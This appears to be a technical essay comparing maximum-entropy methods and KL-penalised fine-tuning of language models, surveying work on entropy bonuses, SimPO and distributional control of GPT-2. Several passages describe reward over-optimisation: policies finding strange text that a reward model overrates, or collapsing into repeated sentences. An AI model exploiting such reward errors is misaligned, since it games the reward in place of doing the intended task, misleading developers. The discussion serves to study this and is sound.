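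In 1981 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen described a case where the rule's answer itself looks wrong. Judy Benjamin, a lost soldier, thinks she is equally likely to be in Blue or Red territory and, if she is in Red, equally likely to be in the headquarters area or the rest of it. She then hears by radio that if she is in Red, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the headquarters area. Most people feel this gives her no information about whether she is in Red, but minimising KL divergence raises the probability of Blue from 50% to 53.3%. That probability rises for any odds other than 1 to 1, whichever area they favour, so this is the same problem as Friedman and Shimony's.

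The result can be defended. If the message had ruled out the rest of Red altogether, Bayes' rule would have raised the probability of Blue to two thirds. A rule that left Blue at 50% for every lesser degree of confidence would have to jump from 50% to two thirds at certainty. It is still disputed whether this makes the intermediate answers right.

The same arithmetic applies to language models. Suppose the reference model mentions a drug dose in half its replies and adds a warning to half of those. The developer asks for a warning in 75% of the replies that mention a dose. The closest policy that meets this request also mentions a dose less often, in 46.7% of replies, although the developer didn't ask for that. The developer can measure this side effect and, if it is unwelcome, add a second constraint that keeps the share of dose replies at 50%.

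### Why a sample average should count as exact

All these arguments start from a known expectation, but data provide only a finite sample. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, asks what justifies the usual rule of setting the expectation equal to the sample average, and points out that there are other ways to turn data into constraints. He finds Jaynes's argument for the usual rule unsatisfactory, and concludes that the choice of rule is crucial to whether the method conflicts with Bayesian conditioning. The example of 1,000 replies shows how the choice could matter, because "these replies averaged 4" is an event with a probability, while "the expected score is 4" is a claim about the process that produced them.

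The discussion at *The zen of maxent as a generalization of Bayes updates*, another LessWrong post, illustrates the gap with Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. If 8 of 10 users approve of a model's replies, the rule gives the next user a 75% chance of approving, rather than the observed 80%. The difference shrinks as the sample grows, and with 800 approvals out of 1,000 the rule gives 79.9%. Statisticians have remedies for small samples, but the maximum-entropy principle itself includes none of them. Bogert and Kothe note that it requires error-free inputs.

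### A forecast that is safe in the worst case

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, give a justification that needs neither a prior nor a definition of ignorance. They credit the basic result to Flemming Topsøe, who published it in 1979, and extend it to other ways of scoring a forecast. For the three replies, the game goes as follows:

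1. A forecaster announces a probability q(y) for each reply y.
2. An opponent, whom game theorists call Nature, chooses any distribution P with a mean score of 4.
3. Chance draws a reply from P, and the forecaster loses −ln q(y).

The loss is small if the forecaster gave the reply a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The forecaster tries to minimize the expected loss under Nature's most damaging choice.

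Suppose the forecaster announces the maximum-entropy distribution, p. Because p is proportional to exp(λ·φ), the loss −ln p(y) is a linear function of the score, so the expected loss depends only on the mean score, which is fixed at 4. It is 0.90 nats, the entropy of p, whether Nature chooses "cautious", "split" or any other distribution with that mean.

Only p guarantees an expected loss of no more than 0.90. If the true distribution is p, every other forecast has a higher expected loss, because expected logarithmic loss is lowest when the forecast matches the true distribution. The Bayesian forecast of 12.5%, 25% and 62.5% has a worst-case expected loss of 0.93. For "cautious", the worst case is infinite, because it gives reply A zero probability and reply A occurs a quarter of the time under "split".

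The same reasoning applies when the reference model π0 is non-uniform, if the forecaster is scored by how much it improves on announcing π0. The exponential tilt guarantees an expected improvement equal to its KL divergence from π0, and no other forecast guarantees as much. In the example with four replies and a target of 1.5, that improvement is 0.116 nats.

Grünwald and Dawid do not present this as a vindication. They take a neutral position on maximum entropy, observe that worst-case reasoning has problems of its own, and say that the conflict with Bayesian updating carries over to their general version. The result also depends on the logarithmic loss. Their formulas for other losses, applied to the three replies, give different forecasts:

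| How the forecaster loses points | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic loss | 11.6% | 26.8% | 61.6% |
| Squared error (the Brier score) | 8.3% | 33.3% | 58.3% |
| One point for a wrong guess | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, the forecaster has to name a single reply. When the mean is exactly 4, always naming C and naming B up to a third of the time are equally safe, and no strategy is safer. When the mean is higher, always naming C is safer than any other strategy. So even within this theory, protecting against the worst case does not always require randomness.

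### From beliefs to behaviour

Logarithmic loss suits a model meant to predict. Language models minimise it when they first learn from text, and it would also suit a model meant to reproduce a surveyed population's answers from their published averages. In the survey case, the unknown distribution is real, and the game describes the developer's problem fairly well.

An assistant's developer, by contrast, can sample its replies at will, so there is no hidden distribution to estimate. A target of 4 is an instruction about what the policy should do. Friedman and Shimony's objection then no longer applies, because nobody is updating a belief, but neither does Jaynes's argument. "Cautious" would be an unjustified estimate of the rival's chatbot, but a developer can choose it as a policy without making any claim about the world, and it avoids the worst reply. A developer might well also prefer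 the second row of the accuracy and politeness table, where no reply is both inaccurate and rude.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, responded to Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian account of the KL penalty. He agreed that it was useful to separate the target distribution from the training method. But he argued that the best action is usually not random, so developers should often want a policy with zero entropy, which picks whatever output looks best by the model's estimates. His argument holds mathematically when a user wants one answer and the reward is trustworthy, because the average reward of a mixed policy is a weighted average of its replies' rewards, which cannot exceed the reward of the best reply.

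Christiano allowed an exception for repeated sampling without memory. Suppose exactly one of two solutions to a problem works, with chances of 60% and 40%. A model that always offers the first succeeds 60% of the time, however often the user asks. If the user can ask twice and the model cannot remember its first attempt, the best policy offers the first solution 60% of the time and succeeds 76% of the time. A model that remembers can try both solutions and always succeed, with no randomness. Christiano therefore preferred to build variety into the reward, for example by rewarding a solution that works when earlier ones have failed. He saw keeping the policy close to the original model as a shortcut, useful mainly for maintaining exploration and for slowing the policy's changes enough that the reward model can keep up.

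One commenter disagreed, arguing that feedback may never be good enough for goals such as telling the truth, in which case staying close to existing data protects the model from optimising bad feedback. The commenter added that if the model's purpose is to predict the world, staying close to the data is part of the goal. Korbak thought the disagreement depended on whether a language model is a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts. He conceded that for a decision-maker, staying close might have only instrumental value. Another commenter replied that if variety matters in itself, it should be part of the objective.

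Christiano's argument seems right about assistants, as long as the scores are accurate. A developer who trusted the scores completely would have no reason to ask for an average of 4 when reply C scores 5. The only reason to aim for a lower average, and to spread probability over lower-scoring replies, is that the scores might be wrong.

### A worst case over errors in the reward

A second game makes that case precise. This time the developer chooses the policy, π, and an opponent chooses the errors in the reward. Let r(y) be the reward model's score and Δ(y) the amount by which it overrates response y, so that the true reward is r − Δ. The derivation uses a standard identity, the Donsker–Varadhan formula:

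KL(π ‖ π0) = max over f of { E_π[f] − ln E_π0[exp(f)] }

where f can be any function of the response. Choosing f = Δ/β, multiplying by β and rearranging gives a lower limit on the policy's true average reward:

E_π[r − Δ] ≥ E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π0) − β ln E_π0[exp(Δ/β)]

The first two terms on the right are the ordinary penalised objective. The last depends on the errors and the reference model but not on the policy. Suppose the opponent may choose any errors for which E_π0[exp(Δ/β)] is at most 1. The last term then cannot lower the limit, and the opponent can reach the limit exactly by choosing Δ = β ln(π/π0), which penalises each response according to how much training has raised its probability. Therefore

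min over allowed Δ of E_π[r − Δ] = E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π0)

Penalised training maximises the policy's true average reward in the worst allowed case. Allowing a larger error would lower this guarantee by the same amount for every policy, so the best policy would stay the same. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), Eysenbach and Levine proved a related result, that reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus maximises a lower bound on worst-case reward under certain changes to the reward and to the environment's behaviour.

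In the four-reply example, the best policy for β = 2.20 has a penalised objective of 1.24. Under the opponent's worst choice, every reply has a true reward of 1.24, so the differences between the scores are all error. The policy that always gives the top-scoring reply has an apparent reward of 3, but its guaranteed reward is only −2.06. Spreading probability therefore protects against errors in the scores, and how much it helps depends on which errors are possible.

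The condition on the allowed errors implies that the reward model does not, on average, overrate the reference model's outputs. This is plausible if the developer trained the reward model on people's judgments of similar outputs. If the developer instead knew only that each score could be wrong by up to one point, the worst case would lower every policy's score by one point, so the best policy would again be to give the top-scoring reply every time.

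The condition also allows larger errors on rare outputs, up to a limit. Suppose a set of outputs has a small probability ε under the reference model, and the reward model overrates those outputs by δ points and scores the rest correctly. The last term in the inequality stays small until δ approaches β ln(1/ε). Beyond that, each extra point of error weakens the guarantee by about one point. With β = 0.5 and ε = 1%, the threshold is 2.3 points, so an error of 2 points weakens the guarantee by 0.21, while an error of 5 points weakens it by 2.70. For outputs with a total probability of one in a million, the threshold is 6.9 points. The penalty therefore doesn't protect against a reward model that scores some strange string of characters hundreds of points too high.

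This justification also applies to the maximum-entropy method when the target is above the reference model's mean, with β equal to 1/λ. But the developer can't choose the amount of protection against errors, because the target determines it, however likely or unlikely those errors are. In the four-reply example, raising the target from 1.5 to 2.5 lowers the threshold for outputs with a total probability of 1% from about 10 points to about 3.

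The argument also gives only limited support for choosing "spread" over "cautious". At a target of 4 with three replies, β is 2.4, and the guarantee allows for moderate errors in the scores. If reply A is a dangerous dose whose true value is 50 points below its score, the error is far too large for the guarantee to be useful. A developer who knows of such a danger should add a separate constraint that the policy never gives reply A. If nobody has identified the danger, protection depends on the reference model, which determines which outputs count as rare and how heavily the policy is penalized for making them common.

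## Whether to start from all strings or from a trained model

The maximum-entropy method's solution and its protection against errors in the scores both depend on the reference model. "As spread out as possible" has no meaning until someone chooses the outcomes and the weight each has before any constraint applies. Suppose a model can answer a question with "Yes", "No", "Nope" or "No, it isn't". Equal weight on the four strings makes the answer negative 75% of the time, while equal weight on the two meanings makes it negative 50% of the time, and neither choice is obviously neutral.

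In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), Jaynes acknowledged the same difficulty for continuous quantities. Maximum entropy can give a different answer when an analyst describes the same problem with a different parameter, so it needs another principle to set the starting weights. For some physical problems, Jaynes used symmetry, requiring the weights to stay the same under any transformation that turns the problem into an equivalent one. No such symmetry determines how much starting weight "Nope" should have relative to "No".

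A developer training a language model can start from equal weight on every string and maximise entropy, or start from a trained model's probabilities and minimise KL divergence from them. Researchers were already using trained models as starting points in the 1990s. In *Linguistic features for whole sentence maximum entropy language models*, Zhu, Chen and Rosenfeld (1999) started with a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. They used it to generate an artificial corpus, then compared how often various linguistic features occurred there and in real text. If a feature's frequency differed, the trigram model had got it wrong, and a constraint on that feature could correct the error.

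### Giving every string equal weight

The uniform distribution over responses of exactly 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has an entropy of 100 × ln 50,000, or about 1,082 nats. If, for illustration, e^300 of these strings are fluent and fluent text scores about 10 points more than gibberish, then fluent text starts with about e^−782 of the probability. The tilt multiplies its odds against gibberish by e^(10λ), so fluent text reaches half the probability only when 10λ is about 782, which makes λ about 78.

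A multiplier that large greatly amplifies small differences between good answers. If one fluent answer scores 0.1 points more than another, the tilt multiplies its relative odds by e^7.8, or about 2,400. A reward model could easily be wrong by 0.1 points on a scale like this, so its errors would largely determine which answers the policy gives. The multiplier needed to remove the gibberish therefore also removes the variety among good answers that the method was supposed to preserve. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever gibberish vastly outnumbers fluent text.

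The change is also abrupt. The probability of fluent text rises from about six in a million at λ = 77 to 99.97% at λ = 79.

A maximum-entropy policy can match the target average and still produce gibberish some of the time. Suppose gibberish scores 0, most fluent answers score 10, some score 9, and the target is 9. A policy that always gives a fluent 9-point answer has an entropy of at most 300 nats. A policy that gives a 10-point answer nine times in ten and gibberish the rest of the time has the same mean score, but its entropy is 0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × 1,082 + 0.3, or about 378 nats. Maximizing entropy therefore favors the second policy.

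Starting from a trained model avoids the problem because the model already gives gibberish very little probability. If 0.1% of its responses are gibberish, a multiplier of 0.5 cuts that to less than 0.001%. At the same multiplier, a gap of 0.1 points between two fluent answers changes their odds by only 5%.

### Longer answers have more entropy

The uniform starting point also puts nearly all its probability on strings of the maximum length, whereas real responses vary in length. This happens because each extra token multiplies the number of possible strings by 50,000. Among all strings of up to 100 tokens, only about one in 50,000 is shorter than 100 tokens.

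The usual way to train towards high entropy is an entropy bonus. The developer maximises

average score under π + α · H(π)

where the entropy coefficient α is a fixed price, like β in ordinary reward training. The ideal solution is the exponential tilt of the uniform distribution with λ = 1/α. In the example, fluent text has about 3 nats per token, so lengthening a response from 100 to 200 tokens adds 300 nats. With α = 0.1 the bonus for doing so is 30 points, three times the difference between fluent text and gibberish. KL divergence has no comparable preference for length, because the reference model includes its own probabilities of stopping.

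One remedy is to divide each response's log-probability by its number of tokens, |y|, before averaging. Setting the derivative to zero then gives

ln π(y) = |y| · (r(y) − c)/α − 1

where r(y) is the score and c is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. Under the ordinary bonus, two responses with equal scores are equally likely. Under this version they have nearly equal log-probabilities per token, so the longer one is usually less likely as a whole. Length no longer earns a bonus in itself, but the solution is no longer the maximum-entropy distribution either.

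Trained models also have a problem with length. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measured base models with 0.4 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their entropy per token rose as they wrote longer passages, while their log loss per token on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. Earlier work had found that generation errors increase along with the entropy, probably because the model occasionally picks a rare token and then has to continue from it. On ordinary prose, the gap between entropy and log loss was only slightly smaller in larger models. At the rate typical of newer model families, reducing it tenfold would take roughly 50 million times as much data. Some of the entropy in a long response therefore comes from accumulated mistakes, and an entropy bonus also rewards that part.

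### Entropy bonuses in language-model training

Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, derives a general version of the string-counting argument. In addition to ordinary training error, an entropy bonus can cost a policy up to

α · (T ln V − ln N)

points of reward, where T is the maximum length, V is the size of the vocabulary and N is the number of optimal responses. If all the fluent strings in the example are optimal, this is 782α, so limiting the possible loss to one point requires α to be below about 0.0013. Shen also ran a synthetic test with 100,000 possible actions. The bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but not when only a handful were.

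The damage builds up with each token. If a bonus moves 0.1% of the probability at each step to nonsensical tokens, about 40% of 512-token responses will contain at least one, as will more than 98% of 4,096-token responses. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in *TRE* by training a small Qwen model with different length limits. On competition mathematics, mild bonuses improved accuracy with a limit of 512 tokens, but every coefficient they tried reduced it with limits of 4,096 tokens or more. Bonuses did more harm in Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. There, a coefficient of 0.01 cut accuracy from 64% to almost zero even with a limit of 512 tokens.

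The coefficient is hard to choose, as the abrupt change in the string-counting example would suggest. For a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) treats a coefficient of 0.005 as slightly too high, whereas 0.001 did not make entropy explode. A survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), describes the role of entropy bonuses in language-model training as still unclear, although they are well understood in classical reinforcement learning.

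Shen's remedy, like that of Huang and colleagues, rewards entropy only among tokens that are already plausible under the model. In the better of Huang and colleagues' two versions, those are the most likely tokens that together make up 99% of the probability. This version beat training without an entropy bonus in all six of their comparisons, whereas the ordinary bonus did worse than no bonus in four. On Countdown, its gains were just under 3 percentage points. These experiments had no KL penalty, but the remedy still uses a trained model as its starting point, because the model's probabilities determine which tokens count. The study provides little evidence about over-optimisation, because Huang and colleagues treated the reward as correct and left reward hacking out of scope.

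### *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*

The most direct comparison of the two starting points is by Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Some runs had a KL penalty, with β = 0.05 as the standard setting. Others had a length-normalised entropy bonus instead, with six coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5. GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries against human-written ones.

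The results depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. At 10⁻⁶, a rate at which the KL penalty works well, the 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised regardless of the entropy coefficient. Lowering the rate to 10⁻⁷ gave reasonably strong results, but the entropy bonus doesn't seem to be the reason, because a run with a coefficient of zero won about half its comparisons. That is about the same as successful runs with a KL penalty (50–55%) and well above the starting model (30–35%). The entropy bonus fell during training in the successful runs and rose in the over-optimised ones.

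The 2.8-billion-parameter model did worse. Çağatan and Akgün lowered the learning rate to 10⁻⁷ and then to 5 × 10⁻⁸, but every entropy-bonus run still over-optimised badly and none beat the starting model. Training with a KL penalty succeeded at 10⁻⁶ over the same number of steps. Size alone does not explain the failures, because the 6.9-billion-parameter model, like the smallest one, drifted steadily from its starting point without collapsing immediately. The smallest model also ended up about as far from its reference, in KL divergence, as the collapsed 2.8-billion-parameter model did, so a distance that is safe for one model can be unsafe for another.

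To check whether the entropy term was responsible, they reversed its sign so that training penalised entropy. This prevented over-optimisation in the smallest model at 10⁻⁶, and a coefficient of 0.05 gave win rates competitive with the KL penalty. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, no coefficient produced a stable improvement. Small ones stalled learning, and larger ones led to over-optimisation. The test suggests that rewarding entropy contributes to the failure, but training without a reference model can also fail when entropy is penalised.

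Çağatan and Akgün's explanation is that an entropy bonus doesn't pull the policy back toward the reference model. Suppose training raises the log-probability of a strange 50-token summary from −300, its value under the reference model, to −100. With β = 0.05, the KL penalty takes 10 points off its score, while a length-normalised entropy bonus with α = 0.1 adds 0.2 points. An ordinary 50-token summary with a log-probability of −100 under both models has no KL penalty but gets the same 0.2-point bonus, because the bonus doesn't depend on where the policy started. Limiting the size of each update was not an adequate substitute for the KL penalty. Even with a limit 2,000 times tighter than the default, the 2.8-billion-parameter model drifted further with each update and eventually over-optimised.

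The study covers more than 40 training configurations, but each had a single random seed, and all used one task and one model family. The collapse occurred at all six coefficients, so an unlucky seed is unlikely to be the cause. The explanation for the collapse is less certain, and the paper describes the evidence for it as correlational.

More importantly for the maximum-entropy method, these runs used an entropy bonus with a fixed coefficient, and none of them matched an average. With a target score, training would have reduced the multiplier once the average rose above the target, which might have stopped some runs before they collapsed. But the policy could still have hit the target with a mixture of excellent answers and gibberish, as in the string-counting example. The results are good evidence against dropping the reference model in this kind of training, but they don't show whether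 matching averages works with a reference model.

### Why SimPO does better without a reference model

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) describes a related method that works well with no reference model in its objective. It modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on a fixed set of response pairs, with one response in each pair preferred, and needs no separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the tilt so that β ln[π(y)/π0(y)] serves as the score of a response. SimPO replaces this score with (α/|y|) ln π(y), the policy's log-probability per token times a constant, and aims for the preferred response to outscore the other by a margin, γ.

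Çağatan and Akgün show that this amounts to an entropy bonus. They derive the score from an ordinary bonus and replace α with α/|y| at the end. Starting from the length-normalised solution gives nearly the same result:

r(y) = (α/|y|) · (ln π(y) + 1) + c

The constant c cancels when the two responses answer the same prompt, leaving SimPO's difference in scores plus α(1/|y₁| − 1/|y₂|). With α = 2 and responses of 100 and 200 tokens, that extra term is 0.01, which is negligible next to SimPO's usual margins of 0.5 to 1.5.

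Meng and colleagues compared the methods on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and adjusts the scores for length. Starting from a Mistral base model, SimPO won 21.5% of comparisons and DPO won 15.1%. Removing the margin lowered SimPO's win rate to 16.8%, while removing length normalisation lowered it to 11.9% and led the model to write long, repetitive text. The correlation between response length and log-probability per token was 0.34 for SimPO, but 0.82 without length normalisation.

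The most likely reason for the better results is that SimPO learns only from existing responses. In online training, the policy writes its own responses, so it can find strange text that the reward model overrates and then produce more of it. In one of Meng and colleagues' setups, the reference model, which was also the starting model, had written all the responses in the training pairs, so it influenced training through the data even though the formula omits it. The margin also limits each pair's influence on training. Once the preferred response leads by the margin plus 3, the pair has less than 5% of its maximum influence. Meng and colleagues found that the policy stayed reasonably close to the reference model without a penalty, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied data and language models' general resistance to forgetting.

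Offline training can still over-optimise if the learning rate is too high. When Çağatan and Akgün trained the smallest Pythia model with SimPO at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which suits DPO, it over-optimised at every margin they tried. It did much better at 2 × 10⁻⁷. Meng and colleagues had also warned that SimPO could in principle lead to reward hacking.

### What a trained reference model brings with it

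The drawback of a trained reference model is that its biases remain wherever no constraint affects them. Suppose the reference model makes the doctor in a story a man 90% of the time, and the reward model gives stories about male and female doctors the same distribution of scores. Tilting then leaves the figure at 90%, however high the target for the average score. The base model's tendency to pick 7 when asked for a random number would remain in the same way.

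Gaps in the reference model also survive training. If a good response has a probability of one in a trillion under the reference model, it needs an advantage of 27.6 nats to become as likely as all other responses combined. When λ is 0.5, that means scoring 55 points higher. DPO has a similar weakness. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO's implied scores are poorly calibrated for responses that are very unlikely under the reference model.

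DPO can also stop too early when the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that the strength of the training signal depends on how much the policy has improved relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response is 50 nats higher than for the preferred one, and training has narrowed the gap to 20. With β = 0.1, the training signal from this pair is now less than 5% of its maximum, although the policy still gives the rejected response a much higher probability. Removing the reference model would restore the signal for this pair, but it would also remove the protection the reference model gives elsewhere.

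The developer also has to decide which trained model to use. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) argues that the field has largely overlooked this question, and that developers almost always use the model they have just fine-tuned on example answers. That model follows instructions, but fine-tuning may already have narrowed its outputs. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning left the largest models with too little entropy. Staying close to such a model keeps the outputs narrow. Starting from the base model would keep more variety, but also more mistakes and the insults and falsehoods of internet text. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* also mentions averaging over several reference models.

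Combining an entropy bonus with a KL penalty gives something in between. The ideal policy is then proportional to

π0(y)^(β/(α+β)) · exp(r(y)/(α+β))

which is a tilt of a flattened reference model. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.05, two responses whose probabilities differed by a factor of 1,000 start out differing by a factor of 316. This helps rare good answers and rare bad ones alike, and methods that raise entropy directly, such as quality-constrained entropy maximisation (QEMPO), need some way to separate the two.

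For general-purpose text, a trained reference model seems clearly the better starting point, because a model cannot learn to write from a handful of measured averages. Developers can correct the reference model's known biases by adding constraints, such as requiring that half the doctors in its text be women, but any biases that nobody has measured will remain.

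## Training a language model to match measured averages

A developer cannot generate text directly from the exponential tilt. The formula gives the ratio between the probabilities of any two complete responses, but a language model writes one token at a time, which requires a probability for each next token. The developer therefore has to estimate the multiplier λ and then train a model whose outputs follow the tilt. Both steps introduce errors, in addition to any error in the measured averages.

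Khalifa and colleagues carried out both steps on GPT-2 in 2020, using a method called Generation with Distributional Control (GDC). Smith and colleagues later did the same with newer methods on models of up to nine billion parameters.

### Estimating λ from samples

To estimate λ, a developer draws N responses from the reference model, gives each response y a weight of exp(λ·φ(y)), and computes the weighted average of the feature:

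μ̂(λ) = Σ exp(λ·φ(yⱼ)) φ(yⱼ) / Σ exp(λ·φ(yⱼ))

The same samples can be used for every value of λ, so finding the λ that makes μ̂(λ) equal the target μ requires generating no more text. Khalifa and colleagues drew 20,000 samples and adjusted λ by gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between μ̂(λ) and μ. Smith and colleagues instead maximised an estimate of the dual computed from the samples, which gives the same λ when some λ matches the target.

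Suppose 1,480 of 20,000 sampled biographies (7.4%) are about women and the target is 50%. Each biography about a woman then needs 12.5 times the weight of each one that isn't, so λ is ln 12.5, or about 2.53.

For a yes/no feature with a pass rate of A under the reference model, Smith and colleagues show that the standard error of λ is about 1/√(N·A(1 − A)) in large samples. In the biography example the standard error is 0.027, and an error of that size changes the resulting share of women by less than one percentage point. If the feature occurs in one text in 10,000, a sample of 20,000 contains about two examples, and the standard error is roughly 0.7. There is also a 14% chance that the sample contains no examples, in which case no value of λ can raise the weighted average above zero.

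The weights are always positive and apply only to responses in the sample, so μ̂(λ) is always a weighted average of the sampled feature values. If no such average equals the target, the estimated problem is infeasible, the dual has no maximum, and λ grows without limit. This can happen even when the reference model could meet the target, because the responses needed to reach it are too rare to appear in the sample.

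Adding features makes this much more likely. Smith and colleagues simulated a model with k independent yes/no features, each with a pass rate of 50% and a target of 80%. A mixture that averages 80% on every feature must include a sample that passes at least 80% of them. The table shows how quickly such samples become rare as k grows.

| Number of features | Samples passing at least 80% of them, out of 100,000 | KL divergence of the exact solution |
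|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 5,500 | 1.9 nats |
| 30 | about 72 | 5.8 nats |
| 50 | about 1 | 9.6 nats |
| 100 | about 0.00006 | 19.3 nats |

A few such samples are not enough, because the mixture has to meet all k targets at once. In the simulations, with 100,000 samples, the estimate was usually infeasible beyond 30 features. The number of samples required grows exponentially with k, so drawing more helps only slowly.

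### Fitting a model to the tilt

GDC trains the policy π to minimise KL(p ‖ π), where p is the tilt. This is equivalent to maximising the average log-probability that the policy gives to texts drawn from p, as in ordinary supervised training. Since nobody can draw from p directly, GDC draws texts from another distribution, q, and corrects for the difference:

1. Draw a text y from q, which is the reference model at first.
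2. Compute its weight, π0(y) exp(λ·φ(y)) / q(y).
3. Adjust the policy to raise the log-probability of y in proportion to that weight.
4. After each round of 20,480 texts, estimate whether the policy is closer to p than q is. If so, the policy becomes the new q.

The weight omits the normaliser Z, which only rescales the updates. Dividing by q(y) is important for diversity, because the more often q produces a text, the smaller the update each time it appears. Without that division, frequent texts would be reinforced more and become even more frequent.

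Replacing q matters most when the constraint is hard to meet. GPT-2 writes "Vampire" in about nine texts per 100,000, so a first round of 20,480 texts contains only about two useful examples. As the improving policy replaces q, useful examples become more common. Khalifa and colleagues tested this with three words, using three random seeds for each. Training converged much faster when q was updated than when it was fixed, and the advantage was largest for the rarest word.

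### Seventeen constraints on every output

Khalifa and colleagues first tested requirements that every text should meet, using the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 117 million parameters. Nine runs required a particular word, four required a word from a topical list, and four required a label from a classifier, such as "very positive" or "clickbait". They compared GDC with three kinds of reinforcement learning:

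- **REINFORCE**, a basic algorithm, rewarded for each text that passed, with no KL penalty.
- **REINFORCE with the tilt as its reward**, which gave each text a reward proportional to its probability under the exact solution.
- **PPO with a KL penalty**, the algorithm commonly used in feedback training at the time.

Models trained with REINFORCE quickly reached a high pass rate but generated strings of repeated words. With the tilt as the reward, they generated the text with the highest reward over and over. In the "very positive" run, all 10,000 samples were the same sentence: "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!"

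PPO passed slightly more often than GDC on average, but it was less stable. In its "very positive" run, one sentence about journalism appeared 4,418 times in 10,000 samples and another sentence appeared 3,560 times, so the two made up about 80% of the output. PPO lost variety in this way in five of the 17 runs. GDC kept the most variety overall and ended closest to the exact solution, but its average pass rate was still below 100% and rising when training stopped.

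The optimum of the penalised objective keeps the texts that pass in the same relative proportions as the reference model, so PPO's repetition must have come from ending up far from that optimum, not from the objective itself. The comparison does not show that GDC's formula alone explains its better results, because GDC also used larger batches, with 2,048 texts to PPO's 256.

In a smaller test, Khalifa and colleagues compared GDC with two other ways of controlling sentiment, using 500 continuations of short openings. When the goal was positive sentiment, 56% of GDC's continuations were positive. The figure was 52% for PPLM, which steers GPT-2's internal activations during generation. For CTRL, a larger model trained to follow control codes, it was 28% or 78%, depending on the sampling settings. GDC's text was also the most predictable to a separate GPT-2 model, a rough sign of fluency.

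### Balancing biographies

The experiments closest to matching a measured average used a version of GPT-2 trained on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women, judging by their pronouns. Khalifa and colleagues set a target of 50%, first alone and then with a requirement that every biography be about one type of profession.

| Profession required | Share about women (target 50%) | Share in the profession (target 100%) |
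|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% → 36.7% | – |
| Sports | 7.4% → 31.9% | 17.5% → 92.9% |
| Art | 7.4% → 36.6% | 11.4% → 88.6% |
| Business and politics | 7.4% → 37.7% | 10.1% → 82.4% |
| Science | 7.4% → 28.8% | 1.2% → 74.7% |

Every average moved toward its target, but none reached it. The shortfalls were largest for science, the rarest profession under the reference model.

Part of the gap may come from the stopping rule in the first step. Khalifa and colleagues stopped searching for λ once the squared difference between the estimated average and the target fell below 0.01. With a single target of 50%, the search could therefore stop at 40%. If it did, the model trained without a profession requirement came within about three points of the average under the tilted distribution it was trained to match.

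That can't explain every result. Another run set targets for four professions: 40% each for art and science, and 10% each for business and sports. The model reached 31.6% for art, 20.1% for science, 10.2% for business and 11.9% for sports. The squared errors add up to 0.047, almost five times what the stopping rule allows, so the second step must have fallen short as well.

### Two losses from *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*

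Smith and colleagues offer two ways to train the model. Their "relax" loss needs no estimate of λ. It replaces the exact constraint with a penalty for missing the target:

(E_π[φ] − μ)² + w · KL(π ‖ π0)

With several features, the first term is the sum of the squared misses. The developer chooses the weight w, which sets how much staying close to the reference model matters relative to matching the target.

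At each step, the algorithm draws a batch of responses from the current policy and computes their average feature value. It squares the difference between this average and the target, then subtracts an estimate of the average's sampling variance. Without this subtraction, the squared difference would overstate the policy's error, because even a policy that meets the target exactly will miss it slightly in a finite batch. The algorithm also uses the batch to estimate the KL divergence, then adjusts the policy to reduce the total of the two estimates.

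The ideal solution is again an exponential tilt, with

λ = (2/w) · (μ − E_π[φ])

The policy must therefore miss the target by wλ/2, since the multiplier λ would be zero if the policy hit the target exactly. Suppose a yes/no feature has a pass rate of 50% and a target of 80%. The best policy reaches 74.6% with w = 0.1 and 79.3% with w = 0.01. A smaller w brings the average closer to the target but makes training noisier. With w = 0.01 and a batch of 100, an ordinary sampling error of four points in the pass rate shifts the implied multiplier by 8, while the correct multiplier is about 1.3.

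The "reward" loss uses the estimate of λ described earlier. Smith and colleagues estimate it once from samples of the reference model, then train the policy to maximise

E_π[λ·φ] − KL(π ‖ π0)

The reward loss is ordinary reward training with β = 1 and a reward computed from the measured averages. It minimises KL(π ‖ p), the opposite direction to GDC. The developer does not have to search for a good w, but any error in λ remains throughout training. The relax loss can correct errors during training because it repeatedly compares the policy's average with the target. Smith and colleagues found the relax loss more reliable when they had tuned w well, but they recommend trying the reward loss first when computing power is limited.

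Another option is to keep an explicit multiplier and update it every 20 or 100 steps according to the current miss. In simulations, this worked about as well as the relax loss, but it added another setting to tune.

### Simulations with a known solution

Smith and colleagues trained small diffusion models, which generate numbers by gradually removing noise, and compared them with the exact solution. Both losses were accurate when the task was to raise a common outcome from 50% to 80%.

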